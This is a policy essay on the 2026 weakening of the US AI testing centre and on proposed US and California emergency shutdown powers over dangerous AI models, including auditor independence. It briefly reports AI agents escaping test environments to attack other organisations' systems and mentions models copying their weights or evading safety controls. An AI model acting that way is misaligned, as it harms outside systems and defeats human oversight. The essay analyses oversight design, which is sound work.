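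Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead in AI and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The force's head, Jay Clayton, had been director of national intelligence since August. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term.

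The members come mostly from the top of the government. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays another Wall Street Journal report, names these:

- The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
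- Other members include Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff.
- Outside participants include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser.

The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Officials told the Journal that the group would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks. Its charter lets the administration extend its work or hand its functions to an agency.

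The Force is a policy group and does not test models, so it did not directly replace the centre. But it gave the job of assessing AI risk to senior officials who also have to promote the industry. Clayton's stated priority was speed, and he told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

### Whom the staff answer to

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre.

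If that is right, White House management began around April, the month Burns left, and well before the June order. The cabinet secretary responsible for the centre would also have invited it, which makes it look less like a seizure. The only source for both the timing and the invitation is one unnamed official, whose department had reason to present the change as its own choice.

The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports agree on the direction of the change but differ on its form, and neither cites a written order. An informal arrangement is harder to challenge because no document sets out who may instruct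 the testers or change their findings.

On 19 November officials announced that Cairncross, one of the two reported managers, was leaving. A person familiar with the decision told the Journal that Trump had supported firing him for lack of credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The centre also had an acting head, so any successor arrangement would have had temporary officials at both levels.

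In December the administration was focusing on the companies' own controls. After a meeting with the Force on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor hired by a company can look deeper than a government tester who depends on voluntary access. But the company chooses the auditor and can replace it, which it cannot do with a public testing centre.

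### The case for moving closer to the president

The administration bases its argument on the danger of cyberattacks. By 2026 some AI models could carry them out, and the agencies that defend against them are outside the Commerce Department. The June order called for "coordinated action" across the government, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to protect critical infrastructure. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders should be closer to where decisions were made because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

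Secrecy is also reasonable for some findings. A report explaining exactly how a model broke into a network could help criminals repeat the attack. The NSA has classified information about foreign hackers that a civilian office would struggle to get, and can use it to design more realistic tests.

Others argue that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needed both. Transformer's account shows that its independence within the Commerce Department had not made officials listen to it. In July, Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", especially to recruit experts who could earn far more at companies. The Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million in November, but Congress sets budgets annually, so it is too early to judge the argument by that figure.

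Britain gives this view some support, but its example also makes coordination a weak explanation for stopping the American reports altogether. Transformer notes that the British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Despite these ties, companies' published reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found. They list none from the American centre.

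### What critics fear from secrecy

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order partly supports his view, since the NSA's assessments measure only cyber capabilities and would not show, for example, whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

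Other critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered assessment, but these critics are concerned about the administration's incentives. It wants American companies to lead, uses their models and has asked them to police themselves, so a damaging test result would embarrass the White House as well as the company. Now that the centre no longer publishes its own assessments, officials can ignore a result they dislike without anyone outside the government knowing. Previously, they would have had to dispute it publicly or suppress it visibly.

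The move also leaves the centre's purpose unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that companies can limit what their evaluators see and can dismiss them, so a public tester is most useful when it can contradict the companies, which requires permission to publish.

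### What United States law protects

Under American law, the president may generally dismiss officials in the executive branch. The main exception dates from *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress used that model for many other commissions.

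In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of the trade commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of those causes. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it heard in December. The justices had to consider whether to overrule the 1935 decision and whether courts may prevent a removal from office at all.

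Unlike Slaughter, Burns had no statute to rely on, so the answer in her case does not affect the legality of his removal. It matters more for what Congress could do next. H.R. 9363, the bill FedScoop describes, would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

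A statute could also protect the centre's head from removal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not shield the single head of an agency with significant executive power from dismissal at will. But it left room for protecting lower-ranking officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. The head of a centre that tests models and issues no orders fits that description fairly well, and would be easier to protect than a regulator. The answer to the second question in *Slaughter* could still weaken any such protection, because a rule against dismissal does little if courts cannot reinstate the official.

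The dismissal of the inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within, shows this problem. The president may remove them but must first give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them by email with immediate effect. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that Trump had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the proper notice and dismiss them again thirty days later.

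Her reasoning about the remedy is sound, but it means that a president can skip the procedure with little consequence. The notice is meant to give Congress time to object before an inspector leaves, and a ruling eight months later cannot restore that time. Even so, the inspectors had more protection than the centre's director. If the same rule had covered Burns, the White House would have had to give Congress a written explanation.

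None of these rules deals with the other changes at the centre. Civil-service law gives career staff some protection against dismissal, but it does not generally let them choose whom they report to or require their employer to publish their work. Congress could protect publication by requiring regular reports, without restricting the president's power to dismiss anyone.

### Capture, replacement or reorganization

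The seven criteria were designed for substitute bodies, but they also help to assess a change of control. The entries below assume that the reports of White House management are accurate.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Yes | No statute protected the centre, its director or its reports |
| Real necessity | Partly | The cyber danger was real, but it did not require an end to all public reports |
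| Separate appointer | Partly | The companies under test did not choose the new managers, but the White House promotes those companies and decides how to treat their models |
| Limited mandate | Partly | The order limits the NSA's assessments to cyber capabilities; no published rule limits the White House's say over the centre |
| Outside review | Weak | Members of Congress asked questions, but the framework is secret and the reporting line informal |
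| Fixed end | No | Officials reportedly tied the halt in publication to carrying out the order, but it continued after they had finished the framework |
| Return | Not by December 2026 | The centre had no permanent director and no public reports |

The changes did not replace the centre. It still exists, its staff still test models, and the October report gives it a role in the new framework. The NSA took over deciding which models are dangerous enough to count, but did not remove anyone to do so.

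Ordinary reorganization explains much of what happened to the centre. New administrations rename offices, choose their own officials and move work between departments, and the executive branch had created the centre under an earlier president without asking Congress. If the administration had moved the centre into the White House by a published order, appointed a director and let the reports continue, critics would have few grounds for objection.

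The White House removed a director, reportedly made the centre report to it directly, and stopped the centre's publications, while the budget stayed the same. Whether this counts as capture depends on whom the centre was meant to check. Its original task was to test AI companies' models, not to check the president. On that narrow reading, calling this capture would require evidence that the companies controlled the centre, and the record suggests otherwise, since OpenAI asked the government to strengthen it.

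The narrow reading leaves out the government's own role. By the summer of 2026 the White House was deciding which companies could release which models, and a national security memorandum of 5 June directed agencies to make the most advanced ones widely available to security staff. A public assessment by the centre could show that such a decision was wrong, so the centre had also become a check on the government, and the government had stopped it from publishing. This is best described as partial capture by lawful means. The judgment rests mainly on the halt in publication, which outsiders can observe, and much less on the reporting line, for which the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

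The administration could still reverse most of it without new legislation, by appointing a director and letting the centre publish findings that do not help attackers. Under its charter, the Force can pass its functions to an agency after it reports, and the testing centre would be an obvious candidate.

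## Emergency powers over AI models and who reviews them

Twice in 2026, the United States government restricted Anthropic or its models under existing laws, neither of which Congress had written with dangerous AI in mind. By the end of the year, members of Congress and California officials had proposed powers specifically for dangerous AI, which would let an official order a company to shut down a model immediately.

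An official can use emergency powers over an AI model well only if someone competent can assess whether the model is dangerous and contradict the official if necessary. Most of the proposals do more to protect the company's right to a hearing than to protect the people who provide that assessment.

### Procurement law and export controls

In early 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage government systems.

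The designation rested on two procurement laws, neither of which requires a declared emergency. One covers defense purchases, and the other applies to federal agencies generally and lets an agency act before notifying the supplier if national security makes the matter urgent. Challenges under the second law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

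The courts ruled differently. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended both the designation made under the defense law and President Trump's instruction that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. Its judges gave more weight to the military's choice of technology during a war than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of defense contracts but could still work for civilian agencies.

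The government could not dismiss the judges in either court, so Anthropic got an independent review. Export controls, such as those on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June, are harder to challenge. They normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department wide discretion and exempts most of its decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution, but most lawsuits take far longer than the eighteen days these controls lasted. In practice, the main reviewers were the officials who had imposed the controls.

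### Powers designed for AI

Two bills that would create emergency powers over AI models reached the House of Representatives in July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It would require large developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder step, such as suspending particular accounts. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

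The other bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the secretary of commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

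A third federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, existed only as an outline in November. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, promise "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They also promise due process, but the announcement doesn't specify what would trigger the authority, how its use would be reviewed or how long it would last. Beyer said the bill's text was still being prepared.

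In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies how the law could require AI developers to build in an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His request came after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required an emergency shutdown.

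The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (16 November), recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays reporting by the Turkish agency Anadolu. The legislature would have to pass a law first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra told CalMatters he would move quickly to get one passed.

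The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a ballot initiative, would create a California AI Safety Commission with emergency powers. Alexander Oldham, a private proponent, had already submitted his amended text in January. The initiative had not become law by mid-November, and California still had no power to order an immediate shutdown.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who gives the order | How long it lasts | How the company can challenge it |
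|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | No limit | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
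| California report | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials | Until the imminent danger has passed | Court challenge, including a request for a temporary injunction |
| Ballot initiative | Substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe, imminent loss of control, or active evasion of safety controls | A commission of seven | 14 days; up to 60 more after a hearing | Court hearing within 72 hours of filing, on request |

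The Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened before its emergency power can be used, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An official who knew that a disaster was coming might therefore have to wait. But the bill defines loss of control very broadly, to cover any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could include a fairly minor malfunction.

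The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attacks that alarmed Newsom began in tests, so a company could argue that a similar escape did not count. Whether that argument succeeded would probably depend on whether the exclusion still applies once the model has left the test environment.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could act before any harm occurred, but they would have to meet a higher standard. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The secretary must put the finding in writing and state what would end the order. If the company asks for a hearing, the secretary must justify the restriction. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary has five days to answer a company's petition,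 and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer, the petition is treated as refused.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, the administration could not have used export controls to address such a risk, though it might still have cited ordinary trade or security reasons for using them.

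Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission selects the panel's experts. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The procedure is closer to product regulation than to an emergency shutdown because it normally starts with requests for information or an evaluation.

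### One shutdown order, step by step

Suppose a model built in California gets out of a test environment and starts probing the computers that control a power grid. An auditor working at the company reports this to the state. The company replies that its engineers have contained the problem, and keeps the model running.

The state first needs evidence it can trust. Under California's recommendations, state-licensed private auditors would test models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. Companies would hire these auditors unless the state adopted the suggestion to assign them itself. The auditors, as the main source of evidence, could therefore depend on the company for their fees and on the state for their licences. If the company cancelled the contract or the state revoked the licence, officials would lose the outsiders who knew the model best.

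Incident reports or whistleblowers might provide other evidence in time. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for companies to report a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, though an imminent attack might come sooner. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, but whistleblowers have no duty to come forward.

There may also be no licensed auditor at first. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that auditing organisations must meet, and until December 2027 to complete key work on a separate register of auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If legislators passed the shutdown power early in the year, officials could have it before they had licensed anyone to supply the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues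 in its proposals for federal law that government should do the testing itself until a private market exists. But the testers would work for the same government as the official who orders a shutdown.

The Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, and both answer to the governor. If the legislature gave either of them the power to stop a model, the governor could replace the official who had to sign the order, even on the day of the decision. Replacing that one person could determine whether the model stopped or kept running.

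The order would take effect before any judge reviewed it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, which might mean cutting the model off from the internet instead of stopping it everywhere. That choice requires detailed technical knowledge. If the auditor were gone, officials would have to rely on the company's account of its own system or order a broader shutdown than the danger required. A broad shutdown could disrupt hospitals or utilities that used the model.

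The company could then ask a court for a temporary injunction. The governor has the least influence at this step because he cannot dismiss judges, and a case lasting a few days would end before he could fill enough vacancies to affect the outcome. The courts are also already operating, unlike the constitutional court that was supposed to review Tunisia's emergency. But judges depend on the evidence the parties bring. Without the auditor, they would have to decide whether to believe the company's engineers or the experts picked by the official who had signed the order.

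Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. If the official who gave the order also decided when the danger had passed, this would break Rossiter's rule that someone other than the holder of emergency powers should end them. The company could go back to court if the order lasted too long. But if a newly appointed official lifted it too early, the company would have no reason to complain, and the people near the power grid might not know.

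Finally, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. If it had also advised on the shutdown, it would be examining its own work. A government-appointed inquiry can still be critical, as Flint's task force was, but that task force had not run the water supply it was investigating.

The example assumes that officials want to act. An official under pressure from a large employer, or from a president who wants American companies to lead, may be more likely to do nothing. The Kill Switch Act and the ballot initiative let a company challenge an order, but neither has a procedure for contesting a refusal to issue one. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, by requiring an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could still decline to act, but would find it harder to claim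 later that nobody had warned them.

### The argument for speed

Supporters of strong powers point out that companies now decide for themselves whether to stop a dangerous model. A company that stops one can lose revenue and customers, and its competitors may carry on. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, said in Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that companies could shut down their most powerful models if they wanted to. The Kill Switch Act deals with both problems, since an order to stop a model is useless if the company cannot carry it out.

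Speed matters because an AI agent can attack many systems in the time it takes to arrange a hearing. Delay can also do more harm than a mistaken order. Wrongly stopping a model for three days disrupts its users and loses the company money, but a court can restore access. If officials wait three days for certainty and the warning was right, people may die. This justifies letting an order take effect before a judge reviews it. Three of the four designs in the table expressly do so, and the FRONTIER Act at least allows it when the risk is too urgent for notice.

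The argument is much weaker for long orders. After a week, a judge can hear evidence without putting anyone in danger, and the harm to hospitals and businesses that rely on the model keeps growing. A permanent shutdown of a company's main product could also destroy the company, so a ruling in its favour might come too late.

A shutdown order also cannot reach every copy of a model. If an attacker or the model itself has copied the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), the model can run on computers the company does not control. The ballot initiative excludes models whose developers have released the weights for unrestricted use, though it would require an assessment before such a release. In these cases, earlier testing and good security would help more than a fast shutdown.

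### The argument for limits

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that an AI emergency could happen and that governors might need special powers to respond. But he worries that fear will make officials claim those powers before any emergency exists. He cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought it at least moderately likely.

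His main concern is general emergency laws, which states mostly wrote with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. Many of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. A governor could therefore declare an AI emergency under existing law and get powers that have little to do with AI.

Frazier wants legislatures to set the rules before an emergency. Under his proposal, a declaration would require verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. It would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would also state which powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones. He notes that Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations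 at 21 days in 2021 unless legislators extended them, but only after the governor had used his powers during the pandemic.

None of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. The ballot initiative is closest to Frazier's view on duration, because its orders expire after 14 days unless there is a hearing and written findings. The FRONTIER Act allows longer orders but requires a new finding for each renewal. The Kill Switch Act is furthest from Frazier's view, because it sets no expiry date and does not require the secretary to lift the order when the danger ends.

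None of the four designs in the table requires legislators to approve an order. Britain has no shutdown power written for AI models, but its law for general emergencies shows that such a rule is workable. Under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can issue new ones.

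A legislative vote is better suited to a declaration that affects everybody than to an order against one model. Legislators deciding whether a particular company may sell its product would come under heavy lobbying, and most could not assess secret test results. A court can better judge whether the evidence supports the order. Legislators could instead review how officials have used the power over time. The FRONTIER Act provides for this by requiring that Congress receive each order, as well as a report every six months. The Kill Switch Act requires a report on each order but sets no deadline.

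Frazier's most useful suggestion is an independent technical body, because it would separate judging whether there is a danger from deciding whether to act. But a government can capture such a body too, as partly happened to the federal AI testing centre in 2026. An objective trigger for emergency powers therefore gives little protection if the official who uses them can replace the people who decide whether it has been met.

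### Protecting the auditors and commissioners

Private auditors would be the main source of independent evidence under both the FRONTIER Act and California's recommendations. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues, CalMatters reported.

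The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses some of this pressure. It bars companies from tying an auditor's pay for the annual compliance audit to the results. The auditor responsible for continuing risk assessments must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot hold it back or ask for changes first. The report must also describe any limits on what the auditor was allowed to see. But an auditor that wants to keep a client may still soften its conclusions, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on them.

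Having the state assign auditors, as California is considering, would remove that incentive. It would also let officials send a lenient auditor to a company they favoured, or a hostile one to a company they disliked. Choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms would limit both kinds of influence. There may be too few qualified firms for this to work at first, especially if several have to withdraw because they have worked for the company before.

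Licensing has a similar drawback. California's recommendations would let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. The state needs a power like this because a bad auditor could certify a dangerous model as safe. But an official could also use it to remove an auditor whose findings were inconvenient. The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary in charge of licensing. The secretary of commerce would both appoint the under secretary and issue the emergency orders.

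A simple rule would reduce the danger. While an emergency order or an auditor's warning was under review, the government would need a court's permission to revoke the auditor's licence, and the company could not end the auditor's contract. The court could still allow a second auditor to check the findings. The burden would be small, because the rule would apply only for the few days or weeks in which losing the auditor would do most harm.

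Of these proposals, the ballot initiative gives decision-makers the most protection. The governor would appoint three of the seven commissioners, subject to confirmation by the state senate. The attorney general would appoint two, and the leaders of each house of the legislature would appoint one. Commissioners would serve staggered six-year terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office estimates in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties from the companies it regulates. This funding would make it harder for the governor or legislators to punish the commission by cutting its budget.

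The grounds for removal are neglect, malfeasance, incapacity and bias in favour of the companies. The last is risky during an emergency, because a commissioner who doubts that a model is dangerous will look biased to a governor who wants it stopped. The text gives the commissioner notice and a chance to respond, but does not specify who decides. A hearing before a judge would prevent the official who made the accusation from also ruling on it.

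The initiative also does not say how soon a vacant seat must be filled, who serves in the meantime or how many members must support an emergency order. Vacancies left much of Tunisia's judicial council without a quorum. A commission could avoid this if whoever appoints each member also named a deputy in advance to take over automatically. The Kill Switch Act has no rule for vacancies either. If the secretary of homeland security left during a dispute, general federal law would usually let the president choose an acting replacement.

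Requiring reports to be published would help outsiders notice when reviewers came under pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company must publish a redacted copy of its yearly audit within 30 days of receiving it, so a White House instruction like the one that reportedly stopped the testing centre's reports would not be enough to block publication of the audits. The company chooses what to redact, but it has to explain why and give the government a full copy. The Kill Switch Act does more to protect secrecy than publicity, since freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit.

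The FRONTIER Act also calls for the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on whether the auditors are independent of the AI industry. The president cannot dismiss this official, who serves a fifteen-year term. The yearly report could show that the government had licensed weak auditors, but it could not protect an auditor during an emergency.

Most of these protections fail if one government controls every reviewer, which is a reason to let several governments act. If federal officials ignored a warning, California could still order a shutdown within its borders, and a federal court could stop the state if it exceeded its powers. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say their rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing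 and incident reporting. Its summary does not list shutdown orders among the barred subjects, so California might still be able to stop a model, but without the auditors who would tell it when to do so.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raised a similar objection to the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping limits on state laws.

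Developers reasonably object that fifty states could set fifty different triggers for emergency powers, and that one overcautious governor could disrupt a service used across the country. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states and foreign governments already disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover. Congress could set one definition of an emergency and one reporting system while leaving states free to license their own auditors and to order shutdowns for users within their borders. The ballot initiative already limits the commission in this way and lets companies comply through measures that apply only in California. That limit would protect users elsewhere from an unjustified order, but the commission could not contain a model that attacked Californian systems from computers in another state.
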